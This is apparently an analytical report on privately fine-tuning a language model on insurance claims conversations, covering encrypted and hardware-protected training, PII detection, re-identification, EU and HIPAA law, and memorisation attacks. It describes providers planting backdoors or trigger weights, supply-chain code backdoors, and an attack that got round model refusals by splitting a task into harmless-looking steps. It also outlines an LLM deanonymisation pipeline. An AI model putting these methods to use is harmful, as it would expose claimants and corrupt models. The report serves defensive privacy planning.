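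Some attacks need no hardware. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which tampers with the routing of memory traffic while an AMD machine starts up. Tom's Hardware reports that it gives a malicious host full access to protected memory and succeeds every time. *Mior* (2026) describes a variation. When an AMD machine starts, a security processor fills in a table recording which virtual machine owns each piece of memory. The attacker redirects those writes to a device it controls, so the startup checks pass even though the real table is not set up. The host can then read and alter protected memory and forge reports. *SKYFALL* instead recovers data left in the processor's cache. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covered both attacks in November. Switching to Intel hardware doesn't fully solve the problem, because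 a hostile host can also learn something from a TDX machine's pattern of memory use.

Nearly all these attacks require control of the physical machine or of the host software that runs the virtual machines. The tuning provider doesn't need either. The insurer can rent the protected machine directly from a large cloud company and have the provider supply only the training program. The provider's staff, and anyone who steals their credentials, would then have neither physical access nor control of the host. The insurer would still have to trust the cloud company, but that company has less interest in the insurer's claims data than the provider does, and more to lose. Chuang and colleagues report that some TEE users now check that a machine is in a known data centre, or accept only processors on an approved list. These checks would also make Sardar's diversions harder.

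### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result that only the customer can decrypt. The customer doesn't have to trust the server's hardware.

In one common type, the insurer has a secret s and encrypts a number m as a pair (u, v), where u is random and

v = us + e + Δm

Here e is a small random error, Δ is a fixed scaling factor, and all arithmetic wraps round at a large number. To decrypt, the insurer computes v − us, which leaves Δm plus the error, then rounds to remove the error. In a toy version that wraps round at 1,000, with s = 7 and Δ = 10, the insurer encrypts 3 as (120, 871), using an error of 1, and 5 as (45, 364), using an error of −1.

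The server has two public weights, 2 and 4, and must compute 2×3 + 4×5. It applies the weights to the pairs to get 2×120 + 4×45 = 420 and 2×871 + 4×364 = 3,198, which wraps round to 198. It returns (420, 198). The insurer computes 198 − 7×420 = −2,742, which wraps round to 258, and rounds this to the nearest ten, 260. Dividing by 10 gives 26, the right answer. The server had no access to the 3, the 5 or the 26. The error grew from 1 to 2 in size. If it had passed 5, the insurer would have rounded to the wrong answer, so real systems use much larger numbers to leave room for the error.

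Multiplying a matrix by a vector takes many sums of this kind. Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025), in *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption*, use this to divide a LoRA layer between server and customer:

y = W[x] + BAx

The brackets mark the encrypted vector. The server multiplies it by W, which is most of the computation. The insurer decrypts the result, adds BAx, performs the steps that can't be reduced to adding and multiplying by known weights, then re-encrypts the values for the next layer. Training runs the same exchange in reverse to work out how to adjust A and B. Zama's *Encrypted fine-tuning*, the documentation for the researchers' software, notes that over 99% of a large model's weights can stay on the server. The adapter never leaves the insurer, so the provider has no checkpoints for a thief to copy.

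The method suits only open models, because the insurer sees Wx for inputs it chooses and, with enough of them, could solve for W. The owner of a closed model would not accept that.

Speed is a bigger obstacle. Frery and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about 1 billion weights, on one laptop GPU. One training step on 16 tokens took 57 minutes and 38 seconds, or 216 seconds per token. At that rate, one pass over the insurer's million tokens would take nearly seven years, and the insurer's chosen model is eight times larger. The researchers expect the work to divide well among many servers. If it does, the same pass on the smaller model would take about two and a half days on 1,000 such GPUs.

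Accuracy held up better. The method requires whole numbers, so Frery and colleagues rounded the model's values to 8 bits. After 2,500 training steps on maths problems, the best rounding scheme gave a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 1.2391, against 1.2381 without rounding. Both figures come from unencrypted runs. The researchers compared encrypted and unencrypted training for only five steps, and the results agreed closely.

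The laptop used in the test could probably have trained the adapter unencrypted, without sending the data to anyone, because the model takes up about 2.5 GB at 2 bytes per weight and the GPU had 8 GB. The paper puts the GPU's ordinary speed at about four times the 800 billion whole-number operations per second that its encryption software achieves. At that speed, unencrypted training might handle several hundred tokens a second, which would make the encrypted version roughly 100,000 times slower. Homomorphic encryption will become worthwhile when it can handle models too large for the customer's own computers, but it is a long way from that.

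### Multi-party computation

Multi-party computation splits each number between two or more servers so that no server can read it alone. For example, to split 37 using arithmetic that wraps round at 100, the insurer picks a random number, such as 82, and gives it to the first server. The second server gets 37 − 82, which wraps round to 55. Either share alone could belong to any number, but the two add up to 137, which wraps round to 37.

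Two servers can add split numbers without talking to each other, since each just adds its own shares. Multiplying takes a trick. The servers start with shares of two random numbers, p and q, and of their product pq. To multiply x by y, they reveal x − p and y − q to each other, which gives nothing away because p and q are random. They can then work out shares of xy from the identity

xy = pq + (x − p)q + (y − q)p + (x − p)(y − q)

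Each multiplication therefore requires the servers to exchange messages, and a language model performs billions of multiplications. Operations such as division and exponentials need even more messages, because the servers have to build them out of many additions, multiplications and comparisons.

In *SecP-Tuning* (2025), one step of full fine-tuning on 512 tokens took about 10 minutes and moved 970 GB between servers. The model was RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million weights and classifies text but doesn't write it. LoRA would not help much, because it still requires working backwards through the model and running its attention layers, which account for most of the time and data transfer.

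*SecP-Tuning* avoids the backward calculation. It trains a prompt, a short series of vectors placed in front of the text, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The servers run the split model forwards on split data and return split results. The data owner combines these results, measures the error on its own computer, adjusts the prompt and repeats the process. The method also replaces the standard attention calculation with an approximation that takes less computation. On SST-2, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, tuning took 8.81 hours and 14.22 TB of traffic, compared with 65.86 hours and 67.36 TB for full fine-tuning under the same protection.

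In accuracy tests with only 16 examples per category, *SecP-Tuning* scored 88.1% on the film reviews, better than full fine-tuning's 85.4%. It did worse than full fine-tuning on news topics (81.3% against 86.4%) and on restaurant and business reviews from Yelp (85.2% against 91.8%). The insurer could perhaps use such a model to sort claims, but not to draft replies.

This route splits the weights as well as the data, so it can protect a closed model. It requires two servers whose owners will not collude. If the provider runs both in its own cloud account, it can add the shares together and read everything. The insurer would need a second, independent company, and the two companies' servers would probably be connected over the internet. At 100 megabits per second, sending 14.22 TB would take about 13 days.

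*PriFT* (Ma, Makri and Zisaric, 2026) compares the two kinds of cryptography directly. It uses a transformer, the standard design for language models, to turn data into numerical features, then trains a separate neural network on the protected features. Multi-party computation was much faster than homomorphic encryption, and both came close to the accuracy of ordinary training. A "semi-private" version, which decrypts the true and predicted labels during training, was about three times faster again, but would be unsuitable for an insurer whose labels include "suspected fraud". The training in PriFT is also a much smaller task than LoRA, which changes how the language model itself behaves.

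### Split training

In split training, the customer runs the first few layers of the model on its own computer and sends the resulting numbers to the provider, which runs the rest. Often the customer also keeps the correct answers and calculates the error itself. The provider works at nearly full speed because the numbers are not encrypted. They therefore lack the protection of encryption, even though they look meaningless.

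They aren't, because there is no secret key. A language model begins by looking up each token in a table that lists one vector per token. If the insurer sent those vectors, the provider could find the closest match in its own copy of the table and read the text. Later layers mix in information from neighbouring words, but different texts still usually produce different numbers. The provider knows those layers too, as it supplied them or can download them. It can try candidate texts x′ and look for the one that minimises

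‖f(x′) − h‖²

where f stands for the insurer's layers and h for the numbers it sent. It can also train a second model to translate such numbers back into text.

*Navigating the Designs of Privacy-Preserving Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (Shi, Ouyang and Wang, 2025) measured how well attackers could reconstruct the text during training, using models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion weights. It scored each reconstruction by its overlap with the original, where 100 is a perfect match. Without a defence, attacks scored between 85 and 94. The paper's defence penalised the model for producing numbers that correlated with the text and rounded most of the numbers before sending them, which lowered the scores to between 28 and 47. It also lowered the larger model's accuracy by 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points, and the rounding reduced traffic by up to 74%.

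A score of 40 is still bad for a claimant, because a reconstruction that loses most of a conversation but recovers "knee operation" and a surname would score low and still reveal the sensitive part.

Adding random noise to the numbers gives stronger protection at a higher price. Liu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *PrivTune*, choose noise that makes each token resemble more distant relatives in the table, and add less of it to the tokens that matter most for the task. A setting, ε, controls the amount. These are their results for Llama-3, with 8 billion weights and the first three layers on the customer's machine, classifying film reviews:

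| Noise setting | Success rate of text reconstruction | Accuracy of the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 82.6% | 96.3% |
| ε = 80 | 51.4% | 95.7% |
| ε = 40 | 41.2% | 93.5% |
| ε = 20 | 21.0% | 90.2% |
| ε = 10 | 8.3% | 89.8% |

The strongest setting lowered accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, nearly tripling the error rate from 3.7% to 10.2%. With the smaller RoBERTa model, Liu and colleagues cut the success rate of reconstruction to 10%, with a 3.33% loss of accuracy. Moving more layers to the customer's machine also helps. With five layers there and no added noise, the success rate fell to 52% and accuracy was 94.8%.

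PrivTune's formal guarantee is related to differential privacy, but it weakens as two inputs become more different. At ε = 10, it allows a given output to be up to e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely for one input as for another at a distance of 1. The evidence that the method protects data therefore comes mainly from how attacks performed against it, and Liu and colleagues assumed that the attacker didn't know how the noise had been chosen. A provider that had read the paper might attack more successfully. The method also gives the least protection to the most important words, which in a claims conversation are likely to include the diagnosis.

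In PrivTune, the provider trains the adapter and so has a copy of it, and the adapter may have memorised parts of the conversations. Split training offers rather little to the insurer, which wants an open model anyway.

### Whether hiding the data protects the model

A provider that can't read the data can still corrupt the model, because it can change a hidden number by an amount it chooses. If 37 is split into shares of 82 and 55 and the first server adds 5 to its share, the insurer gets 42. The same works on the encrypted answer (420, 198) from the earlier example, where adding 10 to the second number turns the insurer's 26 into 27. A server can calculate on hidden data only because changes to the hidden form carry through to the real values, and this also lets it tamper with those values unless the designers add a separate check.

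Frery and colleagues make no security claims about servers that tamper with the computation, and *SecP-Tuning* assumes that the servers follow the instructions. Random interference would mostly make the model worse, but a capable provider could tamper deliberately, for example by multiplying by altered base weights that respond to a trigger. An insurer that later ran its adapter on a clean copy of the base model would avoid those weights, though the adapter might have learned odd behaviour from them.

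Split training makes it easier for the provider to tamper with the model, since it has most of the model and may be updating the adapter itself. It can plant biases or backdoors by adding its own training records, without reading any of the insurer's. Jin and colleagues list both among the things an untrusted provider might do.

A TEE comes closest to protecting the model as well, provided the hardware is not compromised, because the measurement will reveal a changed training program. But the insurer has to verify everything that affects the result, because a provider that supplies the base model or the settings separately can alter those instead. The program should check the hashes of the training file, the base model and the settings before training starts. It should also confirm that the finished adapter has an effect, since *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*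 points out that a system can load a valid adapter and then scale its contribution to zero.

Encrypting the file may also make bad records already in it harder to catch, because an honest provider can no longer inspect them. The insurer has to check the records before encrypting them.

### Which route to choose

For the insurer's job, a TEE with a GPU is the only one of these routes that would finish in a reasonable time without losing accuracy. The insurer should rent the machine from a cloud company that is independent of the provider, and still remove passwords and unnecessary personal details first in case the hardware fails to protect the data. It should also price a GPU with at least 24 GB of memory, which can fit a LoRA run on an 8-billion-weight model, because training in-house would mean the conversations need not leave the building.

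| Route | Who must be trusted | Practical model size | Slowdown | What still leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE with GPUs | The chip makers, whoever controls the machine, and the authors of the training program | LoRA on up to about 70 billion weights on one large GPU; full fine-tuning of about the same size on eight | 10–13% on eight GPUs, or 24% with 8-bit numbers | The size and timing of the job; everything, if an attack on the hardware works |
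| Homomorphic encryption | The provider, to calculate honestly | About 1 billion weights, in short demonstrations only | Roughly 100,000 times | The amount of data and the timing of the exchanges |
| Multi-party computation | Two or more companies, to follow the protocol and never combine their shares | About 355 million weights, for sorting text | Hours for a few dozen short examples, and longer over the internet | The amount of data and its timing; the labels too, in semi-private training |
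| Split training | The provider, not to reconstruct the text or tamper with the model | 8 billion weights tested | Small, but with gigabytes of traffic and up to 6.5 points of accuracy lost to noise | Parts of the text, and the adapter if the provider trains it |

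## Pseudonymised and anonymous training data

Before sending the conversations to the provider, the insurer can change the text so that a thief or a curious provider learns less about the claimants. How well this protects the claimants depends on whether the changed text is pseudonymised or anonymous, terms that people often use interchangeably.

Pseudonymised data contains substitutes for direct identifiers such as names and claim numbers, but someone with additional information can still link the data to people. That information might be the original file or a list of which substitute stands for whom. Data is anonymous only if nobody can identify a person from it by any means reasonably likely to be used.

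The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* in July 2026. Under the draft, someone can be identified without a name if they can be told apart from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently.

### One conversation in four versions

Suppose a claimant writes: "Hi, Aoife Brennan here, claim 4471208. I had my knee done at St Brigid's on 3 March and haven't shod a horse since. I'm the only farrier in Ballydoran. When do I get paid?" The claims handler replies that the policy pays from the 29th day off work, so payments start on 31 March. The insurer could rewrite this exchange in four ways.

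| Method | The rewritten conversation | What a reader could still infer | What the model can no longer learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | "Hi, NAME here, claim NUMBER. I had my knee done at HOSPITAL on DATE and haven't shod a horse since. I'm the only farrier in PLACE." Payments start on DATE. | The trade, the operation and the small community. A neighbour would recognise the claimant. | How to work out the payment date from the date of the operation |
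| Consistent replacement | "Hi, Nora Walsh here, claim 8820315. I had my knee done at Hillview on 14 May and haven't shod a horse since. I'm the only farrier in Ardnagreen." Payments start on 11 June. | The same facts, and everything else for anyone who has the list of substitutes | Very little, apart from real places and hospitals |
| Generalisation | "I had a joint operation in the spring and haven't worked since. I'm a self-employed tradesperson in a rural area." Payments start on the 29th day off work. | A broad group of people, and perhaps the claimant's way of writing | How particular injuries affect particular trades, and how to calculate dates |
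| Full paraphrase | A self-employed claimant who can't work after surgery asks when payments start. The reply explains that the policy pays from the 29th day. | Little beyond the type of claim | How claimants really write, and the tone in which handlers answer them |

Consistent replacement preserves most of the information the model needs. Both dates in the example moved by 72 days, so they are still 28 days apart. Replacement also partly hides the detector's mistakes, because a real name it missed looks like another invented name but would stand out among masks.

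A hash of the claim number is a poor substitute, since there are only 10 million seven-digit numbers and a laptop could hash them all in seconds and look for the match. Random substitutes avoid this, and the insurer should choose new ones for each conversation. If "Nora Walsh" stands for the same claimant in five conversations, a reader can combine the facts from all five, and the model gains nothing from the connection.

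Paraphrase protects the claimant best, but it removes the misspellings, anger and missing details that the model will have to handle in real messages. The insurer could combine the methods by replacing names and numbers, generalising whatever makes a person stand out, and leaving the rest alone. Since it needs only about 2,000 of its 20,000 conversations, it can also leave out the farrier's. It could go further and generate wholly invented (synthetic) records.

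### How software finds personal details

The simplest detectors look for patterns. A rule can find seven digits after the word "claim", and a check-digit calculation can separate most payment card numbers from other long numbers. These detectors fail on details that have no fixed form. *PIIBench* (2026) gives names in free text and job titles in prose as examples.

Patterns also flag text that isn't personal information. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026), a set of rules flagged about 1.28 million strings as phone numbers in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. After checking a sample by hand, the researchers estimated that only about 278,000 were real.

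A trained tagger is a model that labels each token as the start of an identifier, the continuation of one, or neither. In "Aoife Brennan here", it should label "Aoife" as the start of a name, "Brennan" as its continuation and "here" as neither. It learns from text that people have labelled by hand, and can use the surrounding words to recognise a name that wasn't in that text.

A general language model can follow written instructions about what to remove. It may flag that "the only farrier in Ballydoran" identifies one person even after the name has been removed. The insurer should run the model on its own machines, because sending the raw conversations to another company for cleaning would expose the personal details that the cleaning is meant to protect.

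Researchers judge detectors by recall, the share of real identifiers that a detector finds, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. The earlier standard test, *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022), consists of English-language judgments from the European Court of Human Rights. Annotators marked each personal detail as a direct identifier or a quasi-identifier, a detail such as an occupation or a date that identifies someone only in combination with others. The distinction is useful to the insurer, but court judgments are formal and carefully edited, so a detector that scores well on them may do worse on messages that claimants type on their phones.

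*TIDE 2.0* (2026) reports that, in clinical notes, pattern matching alone found 56% of ID numbers, a trained tagger found 90%, and the two together found 91%. Across all types of identifier, the tagger's recall was 88% on one collection of notes and 77% on another. Its precision barely changed, so a customer that checked only whether the flags were correct would not have noticed the lower recall.

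Six freely available taggers did much worse on the same notes, with recall between 18% and 51%. They were at a disadvantage because their makers had trained them on other kinds of text or on identifiers from other countries. All six scored zero on doctors' names, apparently because they don't put doctors in a separate category. When the researchers counted doctors and patients together on the first collection, the six found between 44% and 81% of names, compared with 91% for the specialised tagger.

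Chats cause a different problem, because a detector can mistake useful content for personal details. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) tested Presidio, a free Microsoft tool, on tutoring conversations. It found 75% of the identifiers, but three-quarters of its flags were wrong because it mistook mathematics for personal details. Language models given the mathematical context raised up to 90% fewer false alarms and found about the same share of identifiers. The insurer's conversations are full of sums of money, dates and clause numbers, and a detector that masks them would remove much of what the model should learn.

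The insurer can't choose a detector on published scores alone, because products use different categories. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) compared its own detector with recent ones from Nvidia, Fastino and OpenAI, but on each benchmark it could match only seven categories with at least one of the three. Several of the best-known benchmarks also cover only English, which is partly why *REDACT* (2026) offers a test with 51 types of personal detail in 25 languages. An insurer whose claimants also write in Polish should measure recall in Polish.

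### What 99% recall leaves behind

If each of the 20,000 conversations contains three identifiers, there are 60,000 in all. A detector with 99% recall finds 59,400 and leaves 600 in the file. Published results on real text are well below 99%:

| Detector and text | Recall | Missed out of 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical detector | 99% | 600 |
| Specialised tagger, first collection of clinical notes | 88% | 7,200 |
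| Specialised tagger, second collection | 77% | 13,800 |
| Presidio, tutoring chats | 75% | About 15,000 |
| Best of the six free taggers, first collection of clinical notes | 51% | 29,400 |

The share of conversations that still contain an identifier is higher than the detector's miss rate. If misses are independent, a detector with 88% recall finds all three identifiers in a conversation 68% of the time (0.88³), so nearly a third of the conversations would still contain at least one. Repetition makes this worse, because a name that appears five times is hidden only if the detector finds it all five times. The insurer can largely fix that by searching the rest of the conversation for each name the detector finds.

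Misses probably aren't independent, though. A detector is more likely to overlook an unusual name than a common one, and a person with an unusual name is easier to find.

Sending fewer conversations helps more than a slightly better detector would. With 2,000 conversations there are 6,000 identifiers, of which a detector with 99% recall would miss 60. Staff can then check a random sample of the cleaned file by hand. If they read 300 conversations and find nothing, the insurer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the conversations (20 of the 2,000) contain a missed identifier, since (1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This is much better than sending an untested file, but the insurer still couldn't promise that every claimant's name had gone.

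### k-anonymity

K-anonymity measures how well people blend in within a table. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers belongs to at least k people. Suppose an insurer's table records claimants' year of birth, county and sex, and lists only one woman born in 1971 and living in Mayo. The insurer can replace "1971" with "1970s" or delete her row, and repeat this for other rare combinations until every one left appears at least, say, five times.

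A few columns of data are enough to single people out. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) cite the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's finding that zip code, birth date and gender could uniquely identify 87% of Americans (*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*). The figure is plausible because eighty years of birth dates and two genders give about 58,000 combinations, far more than the number of residents in a typical zip code.

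k-anonymity has a well-known gap. If all five women in a group had the same operation, anyone who knows that a particular woman is in the group also knows about her operation, without being able to tell which row is hers.

Free text has no fixed columns to generalise. Any phrase may be a quasi-identifier, and the insurer can't list them in advance. If a conversation revealed only 20 independent yes-or-no facts about the claimant, there would be about a million (2²⁰) possible combinations, so most of the 20,000 conversations would be unique. To make five of them match, the insurer would have to reduce them to something like the full paraphrase.

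A unique record doesn't always identify anyone. PPC Land (2026) describes an example from the EDPB's draft, a cinema survey with 30 free-text questions. Nearly every set of answers is unique, but nothing in them leads to a particular person, so the data can still be anonymous. Answers to a cinema survey reveal much less than a claims conversation, in which people have to explain who they are and what happened to them.

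### "The names are gone, so nobody can be identified"

This inference is tempting because it used to be roughly true in practice. A skilled investigator could often work out who had written an unsigned text, but doing so took hours, so few people had reason to worry. Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models could infer personal attributes from online forum posts. They observed that the models mostly used clues a human investigator would also notice, and that the main change was the lower cost.

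Lermen and colleagues tested whether AI could identify people as well as guess their attributes. They selected 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News whose identities were known because they had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and links. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each user. It correctly identified 226 of them (67%), and 90% of its guesses were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so a thief could try all 2,000 of the insurer's conversations for $2,000 to $8,000.

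In a second test, the researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The attack had four steps:

1. A language model extracts identifying facts from each person's text, such as jobs, places and interests.
2. Software turns those facts into vectors and finds the 100 accounts with the most similar ones.
3. A second language model picks the likeliest match from the 100, or none, and a stronger model checks it.
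4. The attack reports only matches in which the stronger model is confident enough.

With the threshold set so that 99% of its guesses were right, the full attack identified 45.1% of the people. Without the third step, it identified 4.4%. An adaptation of an older method, which researchers had used to match anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, identified 0.1%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from language models' ability to compare candidates.

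Anthropic had published 125 partly redacted interviews of scientists by an AI. In the test most like the insurer's case, Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 in which the scientists discussed their past research. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names to be correct, though they couldn't fully confirm this because the interviewees were anonymous. The other 22 attempts ended in a refusal or no answer. Refusals offer only limited protection, because an earlier attack on the same interviews had got round the safeguards by splitting the job into harmless-looking tasks.

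There are three reasons not to apply these percentages directly to claimants. First, people who link their Hacker News account to their real name probably take little care to hide. Lermen and colleagues accept that their results may overestimate how many people an attacker could find, but argue that the low rate of wrong guesses should hold elsewhere. Second, everyone in the matching test had an account to find, whereas many claimants have written nothing in public. Third, the cleaning was fairly light, as it left in employers, interests and the names of people the users knew. An insurer that generalised those details would make the attack harder.

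People are also easier to identify when they have written more. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit users across film forums using only the films they discussed, again with 90% of guesses correct. They found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A single claims conversation is short, which helps protect the claimant, but it may contain a rare job, an injury, a date and a town, and a local newspaper may have reported the accident. An attacker would probably identify a small minority of the claimants. A neighbour who works for the provider could recognise the farrier without using AI.

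Missing author labels, as on most of Notion's exposed transcripts, give even less protection than missing names.

The insurer can test its own file before sending it. *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (2025) describes a suitable method using 127 court judgments from the Text Anonymization Benchmark. An attacking model tries to restore the masked words using background documents. In one version these are summaries and reports like those available on the web, and in the worst case they include the original judgments. The insurer could give its cleaned conversations to a model with web access, which it should run under its own control, and then remove or generalise any details that lead the model to a claimant.

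### What EU law counts as anonymous

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so companies have a strong incentive to describe their data that way. Under Recital 26, data is anonymous only if neither the company nor anyone else could identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used, considering the cost, the time and the available technology. The chance of identification doesn't have to be zero, but the EDPB says it must be insignificant in reality.

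The EDPB's draft breaks this down into three criteria: no record contains a unique combination of details about one person, nobody can match a record to the same person's record elsewhere, and nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person that depends on the data. Data that meets all three is anonymous, while failing any of them means further analysis is needed, as with the cinema survey. The masked version of the farrier's conversation would probably fail all three.

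Under the draft, if the risk is significant for even a few people in a file of conversations, the insurer must either separate out their records or treat the whole file as containing personal data. A few missed names would be enough to trigger this requirement. A contract that forbids the provider to re-identify claimants helps but doesn't count as a legal prohibition. Encryption doesn't make data anonymous, because it is designed to be reversible for someone with the key.

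The insurer also can't ignore thieves just because stealing data is illegal. The EDPB accepts that people generally follow the law, unless there is evidence, such as earlier breaches in comparable situations, of a concrete risk that they won't. The Fireworks intrusions look like such evidence.

The central question in *EDPS v SRB* was whether data can be personal for the sender and anonymous for the recipient. After Spain's Banco Popular collapsed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, invited comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. The SRB passed pseudonymised comments to the consultancy Deloitte without having mentioned this in its privacy statement. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected. A lower court sided with the SRB in 2023, but the Court of Justice set that judgment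 aside on 4 September 2025.

In the ruling, as summarised in Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025), the court found that the comments related to their authors because the comments expressed personal opinions. Whether the authors were identifiable depended on the context, so pseudonymised data may not be personal for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. But the SRB's duty to disclose who would receive the data depended on whether the SRB itself could identify the authors when it collected the comments. It could, so it should have named Deloitte as a recipient. The court applied the regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation identically.

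According to the EDPB's draft, even if an insurer keeps the list of substitutes to itself, the GDPR still applies to a provider that only follows the insurer's instructions, which the GDPR calls a processor. Whether the data is personal for a processor depends on whether it is personal for the customer. The draft gives the example of a retailer that sends excerpts from its customer records to an agency for analysis. Because the retailer can identify the customers, the data is personal for the agency too. By contrast, an independent research institute that receives records from a hospital decides for itself what to do with them, so it can rely on its own inability to identify the patients.

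The insurer still has the original conversations and could match most rewritten versions to them by their content. The file would therefore be personal data in the provider's hands, and need a processor contract, even if the insurer had cleaned it so well that no outsider could identify anyone. Only something like the full paraphrase, with record numbers removed and the order shuffled, might not count as personal data. Cleaning the file is still worthwhile because it reduces the harm if someone steals it, but the insurer shouldn't expect it to remove the legal duties.

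The EDPB took a similar view in its separate pseudonymisation guidelines, adopted for consultation in January 2025. SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025) reports that pseudonymised data remains personal if someone could link it to an individual using additional information. After the SRB ruling, this rule is too simple for an independent recipient. According to Inside Privacy, the EDPB was still working on those guidelines in February 2026. Its anonymisation guidelines aren't final either, and consultation on them ran until 30 October.

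EU lawmakers are also debating the definition of personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, that information should not be personal for an organisation that lacks reasonable means of identifying the person. It also proposed that data would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person. The EDPB and the EDPS objected to both parts in February 2026. The second part would have mattered most in outsourcing, where data often passes from a provider to its subcontractors.

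The member states have since sided with the regulators. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the Council's position of October 2026 keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation standards. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position, and negotiations on the final text can't begin until it does. For now the insurer should work with the current definition.

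### The two HIPAA methods

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, is more mechanical. It binds health insurers and healthcare providers, among others, and gives them two ways to de-identify records. *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) describes the purpose of doing so as legal rather than technical, which is easy to see in the first method.

Under Safe Harbor, the organisation removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, account numbers, most places smaller than a state, and every part of a date connected with the person except the year. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a person from what remains. Under Expert Determination, a qualified expert applies statistical methods, concludes that the risk of identification is very small, and documents the reasons.

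Safe Harbor is cheaper and software can do most of it, but it doesn't suit conversations well. Occupation isn't on the list, so software that deletes only the listed types would leave in the word "farrier". The last item on the list covers any other unique identifying characteristic, which should include "the only farrier in Ballydoran", but someone has to notice the phrase. The method also makes no allowance for a detector that misses 1% of names. Removing exact dates would stop the model from learning when payments begin, unless the insurer replaced them with relative dates such as "day 1" and "day 29".

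An expert could approve shifted dates and accept a small, measured rate of missed names. The expert would need evidence, which the insurer could supply from the hand-checked sample and the attempted re-identification. This is probably the better of the two methods for a free-text file that must remain useful for training, though it costs more.

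## Differential privacy and synthetic data

Some personal details will stay in the file however carefully the insurer cleans its conversations, and the tuned model may memorise them. Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the result of a computation. The insurer can apply it to the training, or use it to generate artificial conversations and send those to the provider in place of the real ones.

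### What tuned models give away

Researchers measure memorisation with two kinds of attack. In an extraction attack, the attacker gets the model to produce a detail from its training records. In membership inference, the attacker already has a text and tries to find out whether the model trained on it.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in a tuning dataset, each between 1 and 50 times. They trained LoRA adapters for four models with 1 to 2 billion weights, then gave each model the text that preceded a planted detail and had it continue. Of the details planted ten times, Gemma-2-2B produced 88.1% and LLaMA-3.2-1B 64.4%. Gemma-3-1B produced almost none of these, but 61.7% of those planted 50 times.

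To check that repetition was the cause, the researchers ran Gemma-2-2B again with the same 50 details at every frequency. The attack recovered none of the details when they appeared once, 36% when they appeared five times and 90% at ten. Training lasted three epochs, so the model processed a detail 15 times if the dataset contained five copies of it. The dataset also trained the models to extract and repeat personal details, so a model that only drafts replies to claimants would probably leak less.

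Repetition matters less in real files, where other things vary too. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tuned models on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries. How often a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often their attack extracted it. They suspect that the surrounding text and the name's usefulness for the task matter more. Removing duplicates is still worth the insurer's time because it takes little work, but it won't prevent every leak.

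A model can produce a correct name without having memorised it from the tuning data. An untuned Llama model with 1 billion weights completed 25 of the hospital's names correctly when given the preceding text and the first letter. After tuning, it completed 91, but the correct completions contained only 15 different names in both cases.

The number of epochs has a large effect on membership inference. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack that compares the tuned model with its base model, using only the tokens where the tuned model's top prediction is wrong. If the model was trained on the text, the correct token will usually have become more likely even at these positions. The attack divides the sum of the rises in probability (P) by the sum of the falls (N), and a high P/N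 suggests that the text was in the training data.

With full fine-tuning of GPT-2-XL, the attack detected 54.1% of the training texts after one epoch and 90.2% after three, at a threshold set to falsely flag 1% of texts from outside the training data. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) found a similar rise for a model tuned on company emails, where the precision of extraction attacks went from near zero before tuning to between 18% and 35% after five epochs.

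LoRA reduces the risk, but the reduction varies between datasets. On one set of news articles, the attack by Ilić and colleagues detected 99.0% of the training texts after full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B and 17.6% after LoRA. On another set, it detected 46.7% after LoRA.

Membership inference threatens claimants less directly than extraction does, because someone who has the farrier's conversation word for word already knows about the knee operation. But attackers can also use it to distinguish real records from invented ones in a model's output. False alarms also limit membership inference. If only one in a hundred of the texts an attacker tries was in the training data, a detection rate of 17.6% with a false alarm rate of 1% means that about 85% of the alarms are false.

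All these attacks work on honestly trained models. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) and earlier research have shown that tampered base models or model code can also make a tuned model leak its data.

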